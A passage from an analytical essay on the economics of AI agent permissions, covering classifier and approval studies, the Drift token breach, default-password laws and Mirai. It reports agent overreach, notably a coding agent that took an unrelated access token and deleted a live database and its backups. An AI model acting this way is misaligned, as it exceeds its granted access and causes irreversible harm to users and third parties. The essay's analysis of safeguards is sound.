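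In Anthropic's first tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Often it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic accepted that auto mode might be less safe for someone who already reviewed every action carefully. In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw.

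Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic stopped charging those users for the classifier's computing time. The classifier handles checks that used to take up users' attention. But the agent's credentials don't change, so a command that the classifier wrongly allows has the same access as before.

### Rules that users write themselves

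Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. The user's requests required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

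One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. The third group first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved | Average time |
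|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules, then the user | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so 199 of the 245 overreach actions in that group triggered prompts. Users approved 133 of those actions. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules, so users had explicitly approved about 90% of the overreach that went through.

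"Ask" was a reasonable choice for three of the categories. A ban on spending, for example, would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. But no required action depended on reading private information, so people could have chosen "never" for that category without losing anything. Even so, 23 of 35 chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't know which requests were coming.

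It is less clear why people who wrote rules approved more of the prompts. Those who chose "never" didn't see the corresponding prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. But that can't be the whole explanation. When the prompt was to post publicly that the user was travelling, 15 of the 31 people who saw it approved. Even if the four who didn't see it had all refused, the rate would still have been 43%, compared with 21% among people asked to approve every action. Writing rules may have made users feel protected already, but Yan did not test this.

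Some of the overreach was also harmless. One request was to call the airport and confirm the flight. All 31 rule-writers who saw it approved it, and many people would welcome that call. Excluding that request, rule-writers still approved 61% of prompts, compared with 32% in the group that decided every action. The difference in blocking between those two groups was statistically reliable, but the difference between the rules and the model's review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. No real money or data was at stake, and one short session can't show how people would revise their rules over months.

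Participants in all three groups reported high control, even though one design protected them less. Operators who judged a platform's permissions by how users felt would have missed this difference.

### What an approval does for the platform

A prompt creates a record that the user agreed, and the platform can point to it after a loss. If the law accepts that defence even partly, prompts can reduce the platform's losses much more than they reduce the harm.

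The earlier example of broad access had an expected loss of 20 cents per task. Suppose the platform bears a tenth of that loss, then adds one prompt per task. Suppose also that users catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's test, and spend two seconds on each prompt, with their time worth one cent a second. In this example, the record of their approval halves the platform's share of the remaining loss.

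| Cents per task | No prompt | One prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Loss to the platform | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Loss to users and others | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Users' time | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total cost to users and others | 18.0 | 18.4 |

The platform's cost falls by more than half, and everyone else is slightly worse off. The platform also has less reason to build narrow permissions, because it would bear a smaller share of any loss they prevent.

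Narrow permissions can make users more likely to approve broad access if every extension needs an approval. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases so that the agent can continue working. A system that started with least privilege would then end up with broad access that the user has formally authorized.

### Fewer prompts that are easier to judge

People may still be able to make good decisions about permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and the agent presents it once. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject one because it is poor rather than dangerous.

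Better information helps too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen and collected 960 decisions. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies detailed invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a conventional prompt gives no sign of the problem.

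With conventional prompts, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Showing the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps reduced this to 32.5%. A screen that also connected the steps and stated their combined effect reduced it to 24.2%, but the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with conventional prompts to 85.8% with this last screen.

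The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the combined screen, twice as long as with the conventional prompt. Few people would spend that long on each of 60 requests a day. Sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than they would at work.

These screens are therefore more promising if the platform uses them rarely. Suppose the platform could pick out the three of the developer's daily requests that carried 90% of the risk. Reading those three for 15 seconds each would cost 45 cents and prevent $5.40 in expected losses. A developer who bore only a quarter of the loss would save $1.35, three times the cost of reading. Reading would still be worthwhile at 33 seconds each.

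Safe defaults require no attention from users, and they can match what users want. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant read-only access. Android 10 let users limit an app's location access to when they were using the app. Cao and colleagues found that participants chose this option two-thirds of the time when they granted location access on that version.

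Users could choose that option only because Google had added it, and people who connect an agent at home also depend on the options in the product. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic designs and the commercial products.

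## Who bears the losses and what buyers can see

When permissions fail, much of the loss falls on people other than the company that designed the permissions, which economists call an externality. If that company had to pay, users would depend less on their own judgement of permission requests. Users would also be safer if they could tell a careful company from a careless one before signing up, but outsiders can see little of how good the permissions are.

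### How a platform's share of the losses affects its permissions

Attackers have hijacked home computers to flood large websites with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that the owners of these computers might happily pay $100 to protect them, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using them against Amazon or Microsoft.

A platform that sets an agent's permissions has a similar choice. Let *s* measure how narrow the permissions are, from 0 for full access to 1 for exactly what each task needs. Narrow permissions cost *cs* to build, and the expected loss from the remaining excess access is *L*(1 − *s*)². A platform that bears the share λ of that loss minimises

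*cs* + λ*L*(1 − *s*)².

A small increase in *s* costs the platform *c* per unit and saves it 2λ*L*(1 − *s*) per unit. It stops narrowing access when the two are equal, which gives

*s\** = 1 − *c*/(2λ*L*),

or 0 where that is negative. With the invented values *c* = 2 and *L* = 10, in millions of dollars, the results are:

| Platform's share of losses (λ) | Narrowness it chooses (*s\**) | Cost of building permissions | Total expected loss | Loss to other people | Building cost plus total loss |
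|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

A platform that bears 10% of the losses builds no narrow permissions, although spending $1.8 million on them would cut the expected loss from $10 million to $100,000. Raising its share from 10% to 20% saves $6.5 million overall, while raising it from 50% to 100% saves only another $100,000. If that pattern holds, a legal rule could achieve most of its benefit without making platforms bear all the losses. But the pattern depends on the numbers used. With *c* = 8, the platform would build no narrow permissions until it bore more than 40% of the losses.

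The model leaves out reputation and repeat business, which give a platform a reason to prevent losses it doesn't have to pay for. It treats *L* as fixed, although attackers adapt and move to easier or more valuable targets. It also assumes a single decision-maker, while a real integration has several.

### How attackers used Drift's stored tokens

Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. The Hacker News (2025) describes it as an AI chat agent. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests, and each connection gave Drift an OAuth token.

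Salesloft held these tokens in Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift only as an approved Salesforce app. But the safety of their Salesforce data also depended on Salesloft's cloud.

The attack took months to prepare, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, and Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*:

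1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories and added a guest user.
2. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for its customers' integrations.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they presented the tokens to Salesforce and exported customers' records in bulk.
4. They searched the exported text for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service, which could open further systems.
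5. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token.

The tokens let the attackers read user accounts, customer accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reconstructed what the attackers did in its Salesforce account. They first listed every type of record, then spent hours studying how Cloudflare's support team worked. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

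A website chatbot may need to look up a visitor and record a conversation, but it probably doesn't need to export a company's support cases in bulk. Drift's stored credentials gave broad access, which made the theft worthwhile, though the language model behind the product played no part in it.

Narrower access protected some customers. Sophos used Drift but had not connected it directly to Salesforce, which the company says significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data (Sophos, 2025). The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email integration and read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues report that those tokens gave access only to mailboxes that users had connected, not to others at the same company.

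Restricting the tokens to certain internet addresses could also have helped. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from those addresses, the attackers could not have used them from elsewhere, though they might have tried to send requests through Drift's own servers.

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. One vendor's failure could affect so many because each had trusted it with a token. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* explains that when security depends on the least careful participant, adding participants makes the whole system less reliable. A company that connects 20 apps to its customer records relies on all 20 vendors to keep their tokens safe.

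### Who paid for the Drift breach

The organisations and people who paid had very different amounts of control over the risk:

| Who | What they could have changed | What the breach cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | The access Drift requested and how it stored the tokens | An investigation, 11 days with Drift offline, lawsuits |
| Salesforce | The limits it placed on connected apps | Its part of the response, lawsuits |
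| Companies that used Drift | Whether to connect it, and to what | Stolen records, investigations, new credentials, notices to customers |
| Those companies' customers | What they wrote in support requests | Exposed contact details and sometimes credentials |

Cloudflare heard about the breach on 23 August, 11 days after the attackers first entered its Salesforce account and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and later reconnected them one by one with new credentials. Its staff found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. They found no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. Cloudflare apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools.

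Some of the people affected had probably never heard of Drift. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action against Salesloft and AppFolio, which makes software for the property industry. It alleges that the breach exposed the personal information of more than 72,000 people. They had dealt with property businesses that used AppFolio, which was in turn connected to Salesloft.

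Lawsuits could shift part of the loss to the companies that controlled the risk, but slowly. According to Security Boulevard, almost two dozen plaintiffs had sued Salesforce by late September 2025 over compromises of third-party apps. In May 2026 Salesforce asked the federal court in northern California to dismiss the consolidated complaint in *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, and the court scheduled a hearing for 29 October. Plaintiffs whose claims survive dismissal may still recover little. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that, in a case over a breach at the software vendor Accellion, a judge limited the class to nominal damages and later refused to widen the order.

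Nobody can calculate Salesloft's λ without a figure for the total loss. λ was clearly above zero, because the company paid for the response and lost the use of a product for 11 days. But hundreds of other organisations had to run their own investigations, and Salesloft would bear those costs only if courts or contracts required it to.

### A deletion without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database with one request. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

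The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume that held live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

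On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting loss was much smaller than it first appeared. The rental firms, which had not chosen the agent or the token, still lost a day to emergency work.

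Crane published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards that doesn't match what caused the action. The token's permissions are better evidence because both companies agree on them.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that developers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane wanted to manage domains for live services, and the limits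 Abdelwahab lists for these tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A project token for the live system might therefore still have been able to delete its data. Railway's OAuth access has finer permissions but is meant for third-party apps.

Railway had built a safer route for agents, an MCP server that lets users choose which projects an agent can reach and uses tokens that expire quickly. This agent instead used the token it found.

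### Why buyers may not reward better permissions

PocketOS didn't know how much its token allowed, and Drift's customers couldn't see how Salesloft stored their tokens. If buyers can't see quality, they have little reason to pay for it. The economist George Akerlof showed how this can drive good products out of a market.

In Anderson's version of Akerlof's example, a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would pay $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

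The same could happen with agents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the agents on the market have narrow permissions and half have broad ones. Buyers who understood the difference would pay $30 a month for a narrow agent and $20 for a broad one. The narrow agent costs its maker $27 a month and the broad one $18. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $25, so the makers of narrow agents lose money and leave the market. Yet a narrow agent is worth $3 a month more to informed buyers than it costs to make, compared with $2 for a broad one.

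Buyers can see which services an agent connects to, so a company that spends its budget on ten more connections has a longer list to show them. Spending the same money on tokens with narrow permissions brings no visible benefit and may make the agent do worse in a free trial, because an over-privileged agent often completes more tasks. This differs from the used-car market, where a lemon usually doesn't drive better than a good car.

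A skilled buyer can see some of how broad an integration's access is by looking up the scopes on its consent page, but the page doesn't show how the vendor stores the token or whether an MCP server checks who is calling. A bank the size of JPMorgan Chase can press its vendors for these details, while a small firm has to rely on what the vendor publishes.

Buyers may not see much more after they start using an agent. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, describes data from customers of the security company Nudge Security. The median organisation with at least one agent had seven. The agents often ran on the credentials of the employee who set them up, so the logs showed the employee's name instead of the agent's. Customers of a security company may not be typical, and probably watch their systems more closely than most organisations.

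Anderson and Moore point out that even sellers may not know how secure their products are. A seller who doesn't know can't offer convincing evidence of quality and has little reason to spend money finding out.

### Audits and certificates

An independent evaluation could solve the problem if buyers could trust it. Anderson compares two ways of organising one. Under the US Orange Book, the government evaluated products it intended to use itself. Under the later European scheme, and then the international Common Criteria, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so vendors had a reason to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions or charge the least.

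Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them. That is a small sample, and disputes tend to involve bad evaluations. Anderson and Moore write that some schemes are so badly managed that approved products are less secure than random ones.

A certificate can also hurt the buyer. Someone whose digital signature is forged may want a court to order the release of the product's technical documents. Anderson suggests that a judge may be less willing to order this if the product has an official certificate.

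Salesloft's *Trust Center* is an example of what buyers usually get. It displays badges for privacy laws and frameworks, and mentions annual outside audits, annual penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break in) and cyber insurance. It also carries the notices about the breach. The badges and other assurances may all reflect real work, but a buyer can't learn from the badges how much access a Drift token gives.

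It also offers a more relevant document, an assessment of Clari's authentication and authorization controls. Clari, which has merged with Salesloft, hired GuidePoint Security to do the assessment after recent attacks on integrations. The assessment at least covers the right controls, although Clari chose the assessor. An audit would be more useful for judging permissions if it listed each token's rights, compared them with the rights the product used, and recorded where the vendor kept the tokens.

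### Public incidents

An incident can reveal what an audit missed, but buyers hear about only some incidents. By early September 2025, 22 companies had confirmed that the Drift breach affected them, according to a later report by The Hacker News (2025). An unsigned online list, *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, has 31 entries, about 4% of the 700 organisations that Google considered potentially affected. Some of the other organisations may have lost nothing, and some may have told their customers privately.

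The companies on the list are not a random sample either. Nearly half sell security products, and their customers expect such disclosures. A buyer who avoided every company on the list would mostly avoid the ones that disclosed openly.

News of a breach may also leave out facts that buyers need. After Salesloft's update of 6 September, CyberScoop noted that the company had not explained how the attackers entered its GitHub account or why it had stored OAuth tokens in its cloud environment. Salesloft later disclosed that the attackers had used its GitHub personal access tokens, but its public summary doesn't explain how they got those tokens. Buyers also didn't learn whether competing chat products stored their tokens any better than Salesloft's Drift did.

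### How far reputation makes up for this

Firms do suffer when customers and partners lose trust in them. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace and temporarily disabled all Salesloft integrations, including those for Salesloft's main sales product, in which investigators had found no malicious activity. Cloudflare removed all Salesloft software from its systems. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* warned that customers might doubt the security of the merged Clari and Salesloft platform and adopt it more slowly.

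That was an analyst's forecast, not a measurement of lost sales. In March 2026, Salesloft announced that it would gradually retire Drift. The breach may have contributed, but Salesloft presented the decision as part of a partnership in which 1mind's AI product replaces Drift (1mind, 2026).

The breach led Salesloft to tighten access. Before it brought Drift back, it shortened internal sessions and cut privileges to the lowest level each function needed. It also stopped using personal access tokens to reach its GitHub account. In the model, the prospect of losing customers raises λ above what the law alone would make a platform pay. But this pressure came after the theft and fell mostly on one company. Forrester notes that Salesloft's competitors have similar weaknesses, so customers who left might not have been safer elsewhere.

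Railway reacted faster. Within days of Crane's widely shared post, it changed its API so that users could undo a deletion for 48 hours, as its dashboard already allowed. The change took no rights away from existing tokens, so Railway avoided the complaints that OpenClaw received when it narrowed its defaults. As for the tokens, Abdelwahab promised only to look again at how users choose them.

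## Default passwords in connected devices

For years, makers of internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers gave every unit of a model the same password. Anyone who knew it could log in to any unit whose owner had not changed it. Like the broad tokens in MCP's first sample servers, the shared password was a convenient default that many users never changed. Lawmakers in California, the UK and the EU have since acted against the practice.

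### Why makers used one password

A factory that uses one password can copy identical software onto every unit. Unique passwords add a step, because the maker has to generate each one, store it on the device and print it on a matching label. They also make support harder. A helpline can tell any caller a shared password, but an owner who loses the label with a unique password may have to reset the device.

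Buyers had little reason to pay for this extra work. They could compare cameras by price and picture quality, but the box didn't show whether thousands of other cameras had the same password. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lists this lack of information as one of two major problems, along with the poor security of the products themselves.

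Owners also lost little if someone hijacked their camera to attack a stranger, since the camera could keep recording. They were like the home computer owners in Varian's example, who would hardly pay a dollar to protect Amazon.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a unique password costs 50 cents per camera and prevents $3 in expected losses. Only 10 cents of those losses would fall on the maker and the owner, and the rest would fall on other people. The password is worth $2.50 more than it costs, but a maker that adds it alone has to charge more than its rivals for a feature worth at most 10 cents to its customers. If the law requires every maker to add it, none of them loses sales to a competitor that saves money by leaving it out.

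### How Mirai spread

In 2016, malware called Mirai used these passwords to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an attacker commands together. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months, mainly through 4.7 million internet addresses that they monitored for incoming traffic. Mirai's probes all had an unusual number in the same place, so the researchers could tell them from other traffic. The malware spread like this:

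1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted logins over Telnet, an old remote-access protocol.
2. When it found one, it tried 10 pairs of usernames and passwords, which it picked at random from a list of 62.
3. If a pair worked, it sent the pair and the machine's address to a server that the attacker controlled.
4. A separate program logged in, identified the type of hardware and installed a matching copy of Mirai.
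5. The new copy deleted its own file to hide, shut down competing malware and began looking for further victims while it waited for orders.

If the 10 picks were all different and equally likely, a device with one of the listed pairs had a 16% chance of infection on each visit and about a 90% chance of being infected within 13 visits. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a later visit could infect it again if the password stayed the same.

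The version of the code its creators published on 30 September 2016 contained only 46 different passwords. Some were generic, such as "admin" and "123456". Others pointed to a particular product, such as "xc3511", which belonged to a Chinese video recorder.

Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. It had 834 devices scanning within a minute and had infected about 64,500 within 20 hours. In September, the number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000.

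By the end of November, when the botnet peaked at 600,000 devices, some operators had added an attack on a flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. Unique passwords would have blocked Mirai's original method but not this attack, so shared passwords don't explain the peak. Deutsche Telekom, whose routers were affected, could fix them quickly because it had an automatic update system.

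### The attack on Dyn

Mirai's operators used the devices to flood websites and other services with traffic. On 21 September 2016, the security blog Krebs on Security received 623 gigabits per second of attack traffic, 35 times the average for earlier attacks on the site.

A month later, on 21 October, they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the internet addresses behind website names. The attack disrupted Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn in under six hours. About 71% of the 107,000 addresses in Dyn's sample matched devices that the researchers had seen carrying out Mirai's scans, so other machines may also have taken part.

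The researchers think the attacker was targeting gaming companies and disrupted Dyn's other customers, including the best-known ones, by accident. Some of the commands also named PlayStation's systems, and the same botnet attacked other gaming services that day.

A shopper in the United States might therefore have been unable to open Amazon because somebody had used a camera in Brazil to attack a games company. On the day of the Krebs attack, 41.5% of infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets the researchers later recorded were in the United States. The shopper had no contract with the camera's maker or owner, and the maker bore almost none of the losses from such attacks.

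This geography also limits what one government can do, because a law in California doesn't apply to cameras sold in Vietnam. The law can still help there if a maker finds it cheaper to change a whole product line than to make a separate version for one market.

### From a voluntary code to law

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 327* (LegiScan, 2018), which the governor approved on 28 September 2018. Since 1 January 2020, the law has required makers to give each connected device "reasonable" security features. Under the *2018 California Code* (Justia, 2018), a device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets this requirement if it has a password unique to that unit or makes the user set a new means of logging in before first use.

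The law poses less risk to makers than its wording suggests. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*, it specifies no penalties and gives private individuals no right to sue, so enforcement falls to public lawyers such as the state's Attorney General. Under an amendment in force since January 2023, makers can instead comply through a labelling scheme that meets federal criteria.

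The UK started with a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for consumer devices, published by the government in October 2018. The first guideline was to stop using default passwords. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Under the standard, once a device has left its factory state, each password must be unique to the device or chosen by the user. Compliance was still voluntary, but laboratories could now test devices against the requirement and governments could reuse its wording.

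The UK then made three of the code's principles compulsory through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations. Since 29 April 2024, makers of consumer connected products have had to:

- use passwords that are unique to each product or that the user sets,
- explain how to report a security flaw,
- state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

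A unique password also mustn't follow an obvious pattern, such as a simple counter. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The rules took effect nearly eight years after Mirai appeared and five and a half years after the voluntary code. Makers could have used unique passwords throughout that time, so the delay was entirely in adoption.

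The EU added security requirements to its rules for radio equipment, which apply to most wireless devices. Since 1 August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to avoid harming networks and, depending on its functions, protect personal data and guard against fraud. A supporting set of standards, EN 18031, gives the details about passwords. A maker that follows these standards can normally presume its product complies, but not if the product lets users go without a password.

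| Rule | Duty that bears on passwords | Date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | Reasonable security; a unique password or a new login before first use is enough for remote access | 1 January 2020 | Attorney General and other public lawyers | None specified |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Unique to the device or set by the user | June 2020 | None (voluntary) | None |
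| UK product security regime | Unique to the product or set by the user | 29 April 2024 | Office for Product Safety and Standards | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
| EU radio equipment rules | Protection of networks and personal data, and against fraud | 1 August 2025 | National authorities | Set by each country |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure default settings and protection from unauthorised access | 11 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

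The United States also sets rules for the connected devices that federal agencies buy, relying on government spending instead of a ban.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as devices, and part of it already applies. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

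The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Its list of essential requirements doesn't mention passwords, but makers will have to sell products in a "secure by default configuration" and protect them from unauthorised access. They must also minimise the harm their products do to other devices and networks, the harm Mirai caused. They must deal with security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

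How far each requirement goes depends on the maker's own assessment of the risks. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that a maker may not set the standard by its own tolerance for risk, its commercial strategy or its costs. This limit matters because the maker bears few of the losses and could otherwise accept too much risk. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. The guidance isn't binding, and nobody yet knows how strictly national authorities will check these assessments.

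German industry representatives have asked the Commission to postpone the act, but in September 2026 Orrick still gave December 2027 as the main date. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records a new provision, applicable since 2 August 2026, that aligns the act's cybersecurity requirements with those of the EU's AI law.

### New devices, old devices and the evidence of effect

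These laws mostly govern what companies sell, so they don't change the passwords on cameras installed before the laws took effect. If cameras last eight years and owners replace them at an even rate, the UK's law would have reached only about a third of the cameras in British homes by December 2026, even with full compliance from the first day.

The Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The exemption applies to individual units rather than to the design, so a maker still selling new units of a 2020 camera in 2028 will have to show that they comply.

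Reporting is the exception because it also covers old products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that makers must report even on products they no longer support. They don't have to search old products for problems, though, and reporting a problem doesn't oblige them to fix a device whose support has ended.

There is little direct evidence that the password laws worked. A good test would scan the internet before and after a law took effect and separate the models sold since then from older ones. The main difficulty is identifying the devices. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1.8 million responses from infected addresses but could identify the type, model or maker of the device in only 31.5% of them.

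The size of a botnet is a poor substitute for a direct measure of the California law's effect. Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices by the end of February 2017, more than a year before the law passed. Telefónica Colombia's network lost 38,589 infected devices, or 98.5% of its total. The researchers took this as a sign that some network operators had acted against Mirai. A later fall in infections could likewise have causes other than the law.

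A later rise wouldn't prove that the laws had failed either, because attackers can change their methods, as Mirai's operators did in November 2016. Aisuru, a botnet behind record attacks in 2025, grew out of Mirai's published code and spread partly through software flaws in routers and cameras. Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret, since a regulator may issue few fines because manufacturers are complying or because it isn't checking.

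The best reason to think the rule works is that it makes passwords much harder for an attacker to guess. A random password of eight lower-case letters and digits has about 2.8 trillion possibilities, so ten guesses would have about a 1 in 280 billion chance of success, compared with about 1 in 6 for a device whose default login is on Mirai's list. Mirai's original method is effectively useless against new devices that comply, but it is much less certain how many do.

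### Why "no broader access than needed" is harder to enforce

An inspector can check for a shared password by buying two cameras of the same model. If both have the same factory password and the user can keep it, the maker has broken the rule. Checking that unique passwords are hard to guess takes more work, but the inspector still doesn't need to know who will use the camera or why.

The password rule also takes almost no functionality away from the user. A camera records just as well with a unique password as with a default one, but narrowing an agent's permissions can stop it from doing legitimate work, as OpenClaw's users found.

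ETSI's standard requires unique passwords but only recommends running software with the least necessary privileges, which makers may balance against functionality. Antonakakis and colleagues also urged device makers to adopt least privilege, but they didn't propose a test for it.

An inspector testing an agent for over-privilege would have to work out which scopes each task needs, a difficulty researchers also face. The result could also change whenever a service added a scope or the agent gained a new capability.

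The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a least-privilege rule when it requires that a product process only the data necessary for its "intended purpose". This works well for a thermostat, which has no reason to read its owner's email. But if a company sells an agent as a general assistant for mail, files and payments, almost any data fits the purpose. The agent can then meet the requirement and still have more access than the user's current task needs.

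The secure-default requirement leaves room for a similar argument. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) ties it to the product's intended purpose, its foreseeable use and the maker's risk assessment. A company that copied OpenClaw's defaults could argue, as OpenClaw's developers do, that its agent has one trusted user who wants it to run commands. An authority could answer that prompt injection is also foreseeable. Comparing two devices can reveal a shared default password, but it couldn't settle this dispute.

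Some parts of the permission problem are more like default passwords, because a legislator could write rules for them without knowing the user's task. An inspector could install an agent and check whether it runs commands without approval, whether its tokens expire, and whether its server runs tools for callers who haven't logged in. Such rules would catch OpenClaw's default and the open MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found. They wouldn't catch a token that expires on time but can read every repository until then.

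### Which agents the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The act applies to commercially supplied software that runs on the user's device. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists installed apps and browser extensions as examples from the July 2026 guidance. A web application used only through a browser isn't covered unless it supports a covered product. A company could therefore have different legal duties for the desktop and website versions of the same agent.

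| Agent software | Position under the act |
|---|---|
| A paid agent that the user installs on a phone or computer | Covered |
| A commercial browser extension that contains an agent | Covered |
| The maker's own online service, if the installed agent needs it for a function | Covered as part of the product |
| Another company's hosted service that the agent uses | Not part of the product, but the agent's maker must assess the risk |
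| An agent that people use only on a website | Outside, unless it supports a covered product |
| A free open-source agent that nobody uses to make money | Outside the duties for manufacturers |

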